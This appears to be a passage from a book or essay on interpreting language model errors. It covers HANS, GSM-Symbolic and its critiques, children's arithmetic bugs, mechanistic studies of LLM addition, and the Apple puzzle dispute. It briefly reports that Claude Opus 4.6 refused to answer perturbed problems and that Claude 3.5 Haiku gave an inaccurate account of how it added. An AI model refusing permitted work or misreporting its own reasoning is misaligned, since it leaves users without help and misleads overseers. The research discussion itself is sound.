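The 0% on swapped sentences was a fact about one copy of BERT. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, started from the same pretrained BERT and fine-tuned it on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the starting parameters of the final classifier and in the order of the training examples. These are the copies' scores, in per cent:

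| | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI examples | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| HANS, conjunctions ("the actor and the doctor") | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| HANS, all cases where the subsequence heuristic fails | 1 | 5 | 14 |

Only some copies of BERT largely ignored the difference between subject and object. This variation was not visible in their ordinary test scores, which were all within about one percentage point. A finding like this applies to the trained model that was tested, and researchers have to train more copies to learn whether it holds for the architecture.

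Sometimes a failure does recur across copies of a model. No copy scored above 14% on cases where the subsequence heuristic fails, so heavy reliance on that heuristic, or on one that makes the same mistakes, seems to be a regular result of fine-tuning this BERT on MNLI. It isn't a limit of the architecture, though, because BERT did very well on HANS when McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data.

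The differences between copies also appear in their parameters. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that grouping the 100 copies by their scores on the lexical overlap part of HANS gives almost the same two groups as grouping them by basin. Two models are in the same basin if a path of similarly good models connects their parameters. The behavioural test therefore picked out a real division among the models, though we can't tell from the basins what procedure each group follows.

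### GSM-Symbolic

HANS tested specific rules. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used perturbations to address a much broader question, whether language models reason at all. The researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They generated 50 versions from each template and gave them to 25 models. In a further test, they added a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

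| | Original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b | 87 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Gemma2-27b | 92 | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names in a problem had little effect on average scores, and changing the numbers had more. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered scores by far the most. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing the stronger models eight solved versions of the same problem, without the clause, didn't restore their scores.

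Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated steps from their training data. The kiwi answer fits a more specific version of this idea, that a number mentioned beside a word like "smaller" triggers a subtraction. But the study had no equivalent of HANS's matched halves, where a model using the proposed shortcut would succeed on one half and fail on the other, so the drops could have other explanations.

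### Were the drops real?

Each score on the originals comes from only 100 questions, so luck affects it. In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Desi Ivanova and two co-authors calculated how much, using the Wilson interval. For a score $\hat p$ on n questions, the interval runs between

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

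where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Gemma2-27b got 92 of the 100 originals right, which gives (0.939 ± 0.057)/1.038, or 85.0% to 95.9%. Its 88.3% on the new versions lies well inside that range. Even the much larger drop for Gemma2-9b just fits, since its interval runs from 79.0% to 92.2% and it scored 79.1%.

Using a related test, the ICLR Blogposts analysis found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did better. Two of those four results, for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, may not mean much, because the published table gives each model exactly the same average and spread on the new versions as its instruction-tuned counterpart. The table may have mixed up the two models. When the analysis grouped models together, it found weak evidence of a general decline.

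These tests are conservative because they treat the originals and the new versions as unrelated samples. Both come from the same 100 problems, so an easy set would raise both scores. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, allowed for this by giving each problem its own difficulty in their statistical model. They reran 20 of the models and found a significant change in eight, including Gemma2-9b. With 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result. So the drop was real for some of the models, but far from all of them.

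The new versions also contained larger numbers. One template replaced a problem about 62 toys with problems about 100 to 500, so it could not generate the original. The ICLR Blogposts analysis measured how well Phi-3.5-mini adds numbers of different sizes and estimated that the larger numbers in this template would lower its accuracy by 4.5 percentage points through arithmetic errors alone. Its actual drop across all templates was 5.9 points. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers were larger across the whole set. When they allowed for number size, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

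Arithmetic errors don't explain the whole drop, though. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations that Gemma2-9b wrote in its solutions and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a problem takes four calculations, that difference would lower the model's score by only about two points, but the score fell by eight. Długosz and colleagues also found that the size of the numbers had little effect on this model. They attribute its drop to patterns learned from the training data, mainly because they found no other explanation.

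They also tried to separate the causes by changing how the models wrote their solutions. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program and a computer did the calculations, which suggests it had trouble with arithmetic. Gemma-2b's drop disappeared when it first listed the given quantities under a heading, which suggests it had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. These diagnoses are tentative, since a new format changes several things at once, and Długosz and colleagues say confirming them would take methods such as activation patching. But if the diagnoses are even roughly right, similar drops in the two models came from different weaknesses, and neither was a general inability to reason.

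Mirzadeh and colleagues replied to their critics that chance is the wrong way to think about reasoning. They argued that someone who truly understands a problem should solve it whatever names it uses, so any variation in results is a bad sign. That holds for a perfect reasoner, but we should expect variation from one that sometimes slips. They acknowledge that people slip too, though they think this is rare on problems this simple.

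### Were the irrelevant clauses irrelevant?

All 25 models did significantly worse with the added clauses, so sampling noise cannot explain the drop. The dispute is about how to read the clauses. In ordinary conversation people mention things for a reason, so a solver might conclude that the small kiwis shouldn't count.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems with added clauses, so the study used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new ones. The models' scores fell about as much as in 2024. The study then used GPT-5.5 to remove every problem whose added clause a reasonable reader might work into the calculation, such as a second price from last month. On the 117 problems that remained, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Newer training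 can't be the whole explanation, because the drop also nearly disappeared for GPT-4o, which had lost about 32 points in the original study.

With 117 problems, the test could have missed a drop of a few points, but not a drop of 30. A more serious worry is that a language model did the sorting and may have labelled as ambiguous the clauses that mislead language models. Removing them would then remove the effect even if human readers would find them clear. Using Claude Opus as the judge instead kept 36% of the problems and gave the same result, but the two judges agreed poorly and may share this bias, so human judges would provide a better test.

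Ambiguity doesn't excuse every error in the original study either. One problem gives the current prices of school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

### Newer models

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reused the same 100 problems and changed them in several ways, each at increasing strength. The numbers stayed the same, so the objection about arithmetic does not apply. Automatic checks also rejected added sentences that might be relevant. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Larger changes have more weight in every column except the first.

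| | Unchanged | Reworded | Misspellings and noise | Irrelevant sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 96.5 | 98.9 | 96.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 91.7 | 93.5 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3 | 86.7 | 85.3 | 68.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3 | 68.5 | 47.2 | 72.9 |

The two strongest models barely changed. Irrelevant sentences hurt GPT-4o-mini badly and Phi-4-mini not at all, while noise hurt Phi-4-mini badly and GPT-4o-mini not at all. Because of this double dissociation, the perturbations can't all be measuring a single quality of "fragility". All four models did worse when Golsefid added conflicting instructions, but a command to disregard the problem is hardly an irrelevant detail, and a model that goes wrong may be obeying it.

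The models did much worse when a change should have altered their response. Golsefid rewrote some problems to depend on an impossible premise. o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini pointed this out only 7% to 8% of the time, and usually calculated an answer anyway. The instructions asked for a final number, which may have made this more likely.

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used harder problems, from the American competition AIME, and much stranger changes. For example, they reversed the order of the words or wrote the text up and down the columns of a grid, and told the model how to decode it. Averaged over 13 such changes, scores fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B, which are open models. Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning is overfitted to standard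 text. But decoding is an extra task, and a difficult one for a system that reads tokens instead of letters, so a model could fail because it decoded the problem wrongly, even if its reasoning was good. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer, and refusals are not evidence of how it does mathematics.

The large drops seen in 2024 have therefore mostly disappeared in the strongest models tested since, at least for rewording and truly irrelevant material. Unnecessary steps in a model's chain of thought also seem to do little harm. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted such steps and found a negligible average loss, though one small model dropped by 6%.

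### Finding a cue and finding the procedure

Perturbations give good evidence that a model uses a particular cue if the test changes little else and the errors are the kind that relying on the cue would produce. Researchers apply the same logic when they force a detour in a navigation task or a game, and when they reword prompts to see whether a proposed circuit still accounts for the answers. These tests give much weaker evidence about the rest of the model's procedure.

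In one retraining experiment, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added HANS-like examples to BERT's training but left out those in which a passive sentence implies its active form, as "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". Before the retraining, BERT relied on overlapping words and got nearly all such pairs right. Afterwards it got none right. The added examples still included many passive sentences that didn't imply the second sentence, so BERT had probably learned to answer no whenever the first sentence was passive, replacing one heuristic with another. On a test containing only cases where the old heuristic fails, this change would have looked like progress towards understanding grammar.

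## What do the particular wrong answers reveal?

Marking an answer only as wrong throws away much of the evidence in it. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a boy whose teacher had thought for much of the school year that his arithmetic mistakes were random. One word problem required him to add 2,975 and 1,828, and he answered 3,191. He had set up the sum correctly, but the teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the 1 he should have carried and dropped the other digit. The columns, from right to left, gave him 13, 9, 17 and 3, so he wrote 1, 9, 1 and 3. The same rule explains his answer of 114 for 923 + 481.

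### Searching for a faulty procedure

John Seely Brown and Richard Burton wrote a program called BUGGY to find such rules. It started with a correct procedure for subtraction, made small changes, such as deleting a step, and looked for a changed version that gave the pupil's exact answers. They called these faulty versions bugs, and in 1978 they reported a test of the method on about 1,300 pupils. *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) reports that a successor program, Debuggy, helped researchers find 76 different subtraction bugs in the work of thousands of pupils.

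One of the 76 bugs is Always-Borrow-Left. In 365 − 109, the pupil can't take 9 from 5 and has to borrow. The ten should come from the 6 in the next column, which gives 256. A pupil with this bug takes it from the leftmost column instead, so the 3 becomes a 2 and the answer is 166. In a sample of 375 pupils with bugs, six had Always-Borrow-Left.

The exact answer is much stronger evidence than the fact that it is wrong. Suppose a careless pupil gets this problem wrong 10% of the time and writes 166 in one in 50 of those cases, while a pupil with the bug always writes 166. A wrong answer favours the bug over carelessness by 10 to 1 if we know only that it is wrong, and by 500 to 1 if we know it is 166.

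The program could still choose only among the bugs in its catalogue. According to *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980), the researchers used the program to pick out errors that no known bug explained, studied those by hand and added any new bugs they found. After several thousand tests, they were finding few new ones. This is better support than most lists of candidate mechanisms have, though it doesn't prove that the catalogue was complete.

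### Which bugs should occur?

A program that can change a procedure in enough ways can produce a version that matches almost any set of answers. Brown and VanLehn therefore wanted a theory that would predict pupils' bugs, including those in skills nobody had studied yet. Their repair theory derives each bug in four steps.

1. Delete part of the correct procedure, to represent something the pupil forgot or never learned.
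2. Follow what remains until it reaches an impasse, a step that the pupil cannot carry out.
3. Get past the impasse with a simple repair, such as skipping the step or relaxing a condition.
4. Reject any repair whose result breaks certain rules about what a reasonable solution looks like.

Every repair that survives the fourth step is a predicted bug. The theory also had to avoid predicting what Brown and VanLehn called star-bugs, procedures so absurd that experts agree no pupil would ever follow them. This requirement makes the theory easier to refute, although it depends on the experts' judgement.

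VanLehn attributes Always-Borrow-Left to the textbooks in his sample, which introduced borrowing only with two-column problems, such as 65 − 19. In those problems, the column to borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost one, and a pupil may remember both descriptions. In 365 − 109, no column fits both, so the pupil reaches an impasse, which they can resolve in at least three ways.

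| Repair | Answer to 365 − 109 |
|---|---|
| Borrow from the next column | 256 (correct) |
| Borrow from the leftmost column | 166 |
| Add ten to the 5 without taking it from anywhere | 266 |

If all three come from the same impasse, a pupil might switch between them during a single test. VanLehn reproduces a test in which one pupil first skipped the step, then borrowed correctly, and later borrowed from the leftmost column. This is better evidence than another successful fit, because the catalogue of bugs alone gives no reason to expect these three to occur together. But this is only one pupil, who also made careless mistakes on four problems. Brown and VanLehn also thought the first part of their theory, which generates the incomplete procedures, was inadequate.

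A later complaint was that the method could not diagnose about half of children. Some of them may have switched procedures partway through, so a search for one fixed procedure would fail. Others may have been careless. So the method works well on pupils whose errors follow a stable rule, but when it finds nothing, we can't conclude that a pupil has no procedure.

### What language models get wrong when they add

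Some of a language model's wrong answers point almost directly to a mechanism, like Gemma-2's base-10 answers to base-8 sums. Errors in ordinary addition are harder to interpret. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested several leading models from 2024 and 2025 on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits each. They gave each model 10,000 sums and told it to write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, except for a model that could run code. Most of the wrong answers were of two kinds.

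In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as though one of them had shifted sideways. For 555,555 + 123,456, its answer might begin with 567900, as if it were adding 5,555,550 and 123,456. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum, which a random answer would do about 0.002% of the time. In a close carry error, the first wrong digit is too large by 1 because the model carried when the column to its right totaled only 9, or too small by 1 because the model failed to carry when that column totaled 10.

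Misalignment errors and close carry errors together made up 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Claude made mostly close carry errors, while the other two made mostly misalignment errors, so accuracy fell with length for different reasons in different models.

The misalignments seem to come partly from how a model's input is split into tokens. GPT-5's tokens divide a long number into groups of three digits from the left, with any remaining digits at the end, and GPT-5 was more accurate when the number's length was a multiple of three. Close carry errors look more like faults in the addition itself. They fitted a simple probability model in which each close carry has the same independent chance p of going wrong, so a sum with n close carries comes out right with probability $(1-p)^n$. These errors are like Adder C's random errors, but occur only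 in columns where the carry is a close call.

### Carrying by estimate

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation for why close calls are difficult. They studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as it added three ten-digit numbers, and proposed that it doesn't work out each carry exactly. Instead, it estimates a continuous quantity that they call the carry potential:

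$$\Phi=\frac{r_1}{10}+\frac{r_2}{100}+\frac{r_3}{1000}+\cdots$$

Here $r_1$ is the sum of the digits in the column immediately to the right, $r_2$ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is the whole-number part of Φ. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. For the hundreds column, Φ is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1.

Suppose the model's estimate of Φ is slightly noisy. When Φ is 1.51, a small error doesn't change the carry, because the whole-number part is still 1. In 133 + 242 + 124, however, Φ for the hundreds column is 0.99. The correct carry is 0, but an estimate 0.01 too high would make it 1, and the answer would be 599 instead of 499. If this account is right, errors should be common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare in between, and Wen and colleagues found that pattern.

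They also plotted the model's final-layer activations in two dimensions. Activations from columns with the same digit sum formed a continuous strand, along which Φ changed gradually, and the errors were mostly in the gaps between the clusters for neighbouring digits. This pattern is more informative than the internal carry they deduce from the wrong digit the model wrote, because that deduction assumes the model added the column's own digits correctly. They checked the assumption separately, but a carry deduced from an error isn't independent evidence of what caused the error.

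The next-column heuristic from *The Lookahead Limitation* is an alternative to the estimate account. For two numbers, it should fail only when the next column's digits add up to exactly nine. A noisy estimate should also fail when they add up to exactly ten and the digits after them are small, because Φ is then just above 1. Bie and colleagues' close carry errors include both cases, since a column can total 10 either from its own digits or from nine plus a carry. Counting the two cases separately would be an easy way to test the accounts against each other.

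A model that outputs a wrong digit may still have computed the right one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained simple probes on models adding three-digit numbers. The probes could recover both the answer the model was about to give and the correct answer, even when the two differed. Other probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model would be right. As with the miscounted words in the first section, the failure may come after the activations already contain the right answer.

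### A bag of heuristics

Researchers have also looked directly at how models add, usually with numbers small enough to be a single token, so the model produces the whole answer at once instead of digit by digit. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, on problems such as 226 − 68. They used activation patching to find a circuit in which a few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the final position, and MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. With the rest of the model neutralised, the circuit kept 96% of the full model's performance on their measure.

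An MLP contains thousands of neurons. Each responds to some pattern in the input and raises or lowers the scores of possible outputs. About 200 neurons per layer were enough to do the arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each of these neurons was active and found that 91% followed a recognisable rule. One responded to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when a number was even or fell within a certain range.

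Many neurons each contribute a little to the answer. For 226 − 68, one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180. If another raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, then 158, 168 and 178 are ahead of the rest, and further neurons each add a little to the score of 158 until it scores highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, because each rule is only partly reliable and the rules act in no particular order.

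Two ablation experiments support this. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points on problems where that heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. Removing neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem did much more damage than removing the same number from unrelated heuristics. The heuristics therefore matter for the problems they seem to be about, and when one is lost, others can partly make up for it.

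Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong, to test whether wrong answers occur because too few heuristics apply to the problem. The failed problems had more associated neurons on average, but together those neurons raised the score of the correct answer slightly less. A neuron may fail to respond to a problem that fits its rule, or respond but give the right answer little support.

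That result rules out a plausible explanation, but it explains only part of a failure. The difference in support was small, and the analysis measured support only for the correct answer. A model gives a wrong answer when another number scores higher, so to explain why it wrote 168, for example, we would also need to know which neurons supported 168.

### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the process quite differently. They studied three models on sums of two numbers below 100, concentrating on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. They found that its activations represent a number a by its size together with its position on several dials:

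$$\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right]\quad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

On the dial with T = 10, for example, the numbers 6, 16 and 26 are all in the same place, so this dial records the last digit. The dial with T = 2 records whether a number is odd or even. Since each dial goes round while the size keeps rising, the dials and the size together form a kind of helix.

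To add 36 and 59, GPT-J first represents each number in this form. Attention heads copy both to the final position, where MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a representation of the sum. On the dial with T = 10, moving 9 places from 6 lands on 5. Later MLPs read the representation of the sum and raise the score of 95.

The evidence for the representation is good. When Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in only the fitted helix for one of the numbers, the effect was about 86% as large as when they patched in the full activations. But they could not find the step that combines the two numbers, and could only suggest that it uses trigonometric identities. The account also fitted Llama3.1-8B less well than the other models.

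GPT-J got 19.5% of these sums wrong. When its wrong answer was a number, it was ten too small 45.7% of the time and ten too large 27.9% of the time. These errors look like the carrying mistakes children make. Forgetting to carry makes 36 + 59 come to 85, which is ten too small, and carrying unnecessarily makes an answer ten too large.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this explanation. If GPT-J was failing to carry, the answers that were ten too small should come from sums whose units digits add up to ten or more. They found no significant tendency of this kind and concluded that carrying was not the problem. This result is convincing, even though a non-significant result is usually weak grounds for rejecting a hypothesis. If failing to carry caused these errors, every one of them would be in a sum that needs a carry, and so large an effect would have been hard to miss among hundreds of errors.

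They propose instead that GPT-J goes wrong when it reads the answer from the representation of the sum. Its scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of ten, so numbers ten away from the right one also score highly. The scores also tend to fall as the numbers get larger, which would explain why wrong answers are more often too small than too large.

### Do these accounts conflict?

Anthropic's researchers gave a third description in 2025, when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses what amounts to a memorised table to work out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the usual school method of adding the units and carrying the 1, which did not match what they had traced.

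The three accounts overlap a good deal. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it reads one position on the dial with T = 10. Claude's table for last digits would fit either description. Kantamneni and Tegmark mostly describe how the model represents numbers, and Nikankin and colleagues describe what its individual neurons respond to.

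Researchers still disagree about how the pieces work together. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that GPT-J builds a single representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it. Nikankin and colleagues think that many independent rules each contribute to the answer. Differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark do think that Llama3.1-8B probably uses a modified method, partly because Nikankin and colleagues had found neurons in a similar model that behaved unlike those in GPT-J.

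The most common wrong answers don't distinguish between the accounts. With a bag of heuristics, rules about the last digit support 85, 95 and 105 equally, so an error of ten is likely if the rules about size are weak. Misreading a dial with T = 10 gives the same errors, and so does combining a correct last digit with a poor estimate of the total. A child who forgets to carry can also be ten short. To rule out forgotten carries in GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark had to look at which sums produced the errors as well as how large the errors were.

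A similar comparison might separate the other accounts. The sums 36 + 59, 47 + 48 and 20 + 75 all come to 95. If GPT-J represents the total well and then misreads it, it should tend to make the same mistake on all three. If it depends on rules about the particular numbers, and some of those rules fail to respond, it might get one sum wrong and the others right. The comparison may not be conclusive, because a model could also make a mistake while building the representation of the total, and that mistake could depend on the numbers too.

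### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

BUGGY looked for the rule that best reproduced a pupil's answers, but nobody could then check inside the pupil. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, were able to do both with language models. They asked questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The correct answer depends on the sign of

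$$(\log r_1-\log r_2)+(\log s_1-\log s_2)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numbers and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of their units. The first bracket is the number difference and the second is the unit difference. For 110 cm and 1.2 m the total is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

Qwen3-4B-Base got every comparison right when one length was between ten and a hundred times the other. When the two were within a factor of about 1.6, it got only 75% to 79% right. This pattern alone is weak evidence about how the model compares lengths, because a model that converted the units and then compared the results with some noise would also do worse on close pairs.

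Sasaki and colleagues therefore fitted rival rules to the model's preferences (how much more probable it made one answer than the other), which contain more information than the answers alone. They fitted each rule on 20,000 comparisons and tested it on 5,000 new ones. The table gives the share of the variation in preferences that each rule explained, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

| Rule based on | All pairs | Close pairs |
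|---|---|---|
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| The same two differences, in coarse steps | 0.836 | 0.749 |
| The two lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| The correct total | 0.690 | 0.022 |

The first rule ignores how much larger a number or unit is. It treats comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m the same as comparing 130 cm with 1.2 m, so it must get one of them wrong. It still predicted the model's preferences on close pairs far better than the correct total did.

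Some of that advantage came from the fitting method. The rules in the table were all linear, and a straight line poorly describes a model that computes the total and then switches sharply from one answer to the other. When Sasaki and colleagues used small neural networks to fit the rules more flexibly, the correct total explained 0.356 of the variation on close pairs, still far less than the 0.736 explained by the number and unit differences.

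The gap could have another cause. When two metric lengths are close but have different units, the larger number always goes with the smaller unit, so the two cues conflict. They don't conflict when the units are the same, as with 1.3 m and 1.2 m. A model that used no heuristic but converted units imperfectly would also be more confident when there was nothing to convert. The unit difference could predict this confidence better than the correct total because only the unit difference depends on whether the units match. Fitting the rules only to pairs with different units would help to distinguish these explanations.

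The simplest rule also did badly on lengths that mixed metric and imperial units, where it explained less of the variation than the correct total did, even over all pairs. The version with coarse steps did better, but explained only 0.303 of the variation on close pairs.

### Testing the same rules from inside

Sasaki and colleagues then tested whether the model's activations contain the quantities in each rule and whether changing them changes the answer. They used a form of activation patching that first learns which directions in the activations correspond to a proposed quantity. They took the number difference from one comparison and the unit difference from another, and put both into a third. If the model uses these quantities, its answer should be the one the new combination implies. Guessing would give that answer half the time.

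On matched examples, the model gave the predicted answer 89.1% of the time for the number and unit differences, 80.8% for the two lengths on a common scale, and 77.7% for the four separate numbers and unit sizes. When Sasaki and colleagues swapped the two learned sets of directions or used random ones, the result fell to about chance. The number and unit differences also scored highest in other models and with other units.

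The two methods therefore agree on which quantities best describe the model, but differ on how much better those quantities do. The common-scale account looked almost worthless in the fit to the model's preferences on close pairs. In the interventions, it was only about eight points behind and well above chance, so the activations seem to contain something like the two converted lengths.

The interventions also tested only part of the heuristic account. To work out what the model should answer after a swap, Sasaki and colleagues added the exact number difference to the exact unit difference, which is the correct rule. The result supports the idea that the model handles numbers and units separately, but doesn't show that the model combines them crudely. A model could handle them separately without error by subtracting the logs of the numbers, subtracting the logs of the units and adding the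 two results.

Sasaki and colleagues write that their analyses don't uniquely identify the mechanism or rule out exact computation, and that a model might contain both exact and heuristic methods. A more direct test would be to repeat the interventions, predict each answer with both the fitted crude rule and the correct rule, and focus on the cases where the two predictions disagree.

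## When does a failure come from something other than the mechanism?

Someone who knows how to add will still get a long sum wrong now and then, perhaps by misreading a digit. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a person knows, from performance, what the person does on a particular occasion. Tiredness, distraction and limited memory make people perform below their competence, so a failure doesn't always mean that the knowledge is missing.

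The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this to machines in 2020. He argued that when people and machines behave differently on a task, the difference may come from the constraints they work under rather than from what they know. A fair comparison gives both the same constraints or adapts the task to each. A language model also works under constraints, and its answers pass through several other programs before anyone marks them. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do despite these obstacles.

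These are the usual outside causes of failure, besides unfamiliar positions and variants that are simply harder:

| Cause | How it produces a wrong answer | One way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | The task is about letters or digits, but the model receives tokens | Separate the characters |
| Output limit | The full answer is longer than the model can write | Ask for it in parts |
| Faulty items | The problem has no solution, or the marking is wrong | Solve every item independently |
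| Unclear instructions | The model answers a different question | Add a comprehension check |
| Poor prompting | The request doesn't lead the model to a method it can use | Add worked examples |
| Refusal | The model declines to try | Count refusals separately |
| Accumulated errors | Each step is very reliable, but the task has thousands of steps | Measure the errors at each step |

The last cause is borderline, because small errors like Adder C's arise inside the model but don't show that it follows the wrong procedure.

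Tokenisation is a popular explanation for why models miscount letters. If "strawberry" reaches a model as "straw" and "berry", the model receives two code numbers instead of ten letters. Boman points out that this need not destroy the information. A model could learn that "straw" contains one *r* and "berry" two, then add them. Since the vocabulary is finite, it could in principle store these counts for every token. Tokenisation can therefore make counting harder without making it impossible. Boman cites a comparison of several models by Tairan Fu and colleagues, which found that errors were more closely related to a word's length, number of tokens and repeated letters than to how common it was.

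Sometimes the testing software causes the failure. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) withdraws an earlier finding that GPT-5.4, set to reason only briefly, solved just 7 of 11 problems involving chains of exceptions to rules. That score had suggested the model's success depended on how much it reasoned. When the researchers reran the problems with the same setting, the model solved all 11, and they now think the software probably caused the original failures.

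### Apple's four puzzles

Several of these causes came up in a dispute over Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*. The researchers, all at Apple, studied reasoning models, the type to which o1 belongs. They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n discs to another peg, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
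- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides by sliding or jumping along a row with one empty space. This takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

Shojaee and colleagues compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that answer without long reasoning. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on large ones, which the researchers called a collapse.

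Two further results made the collapse look like a limit on reasoning. As puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought, but near the point of collapse they wrote shorter ones, although they usually had plenty of tokens left. And when the researchers put an algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt, the models failed at about the same size as before. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack problem-solving abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity. An article in Communications of the ACM, *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, called it "truly embarrassing" that the models could not reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi.

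### The objections

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the models had reached their token limit or chosen to stop. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disc solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disc solution about 82,000, while the limit in most experiments was 64,000. One model stopped, explaining that it wanted to avoid making the answer too long. But Lawsen conceded that most models collapsed before nine discs, well short of the limit. Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that with eight discs, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. A model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list. The revised paper also leaves out puzzles with more than 12 discs.

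A second objection invalidated some of the results. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the original paper had marked models as failing on such puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles, and pointed out that most of their models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. Lawsen said the models had been penalised for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible. That is doubtful, because Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, found that OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes called solvable puzzles "logically impossible" too, so a model's calling a puzzle impossible doesn't show that it recognised the puzzle had no solution.

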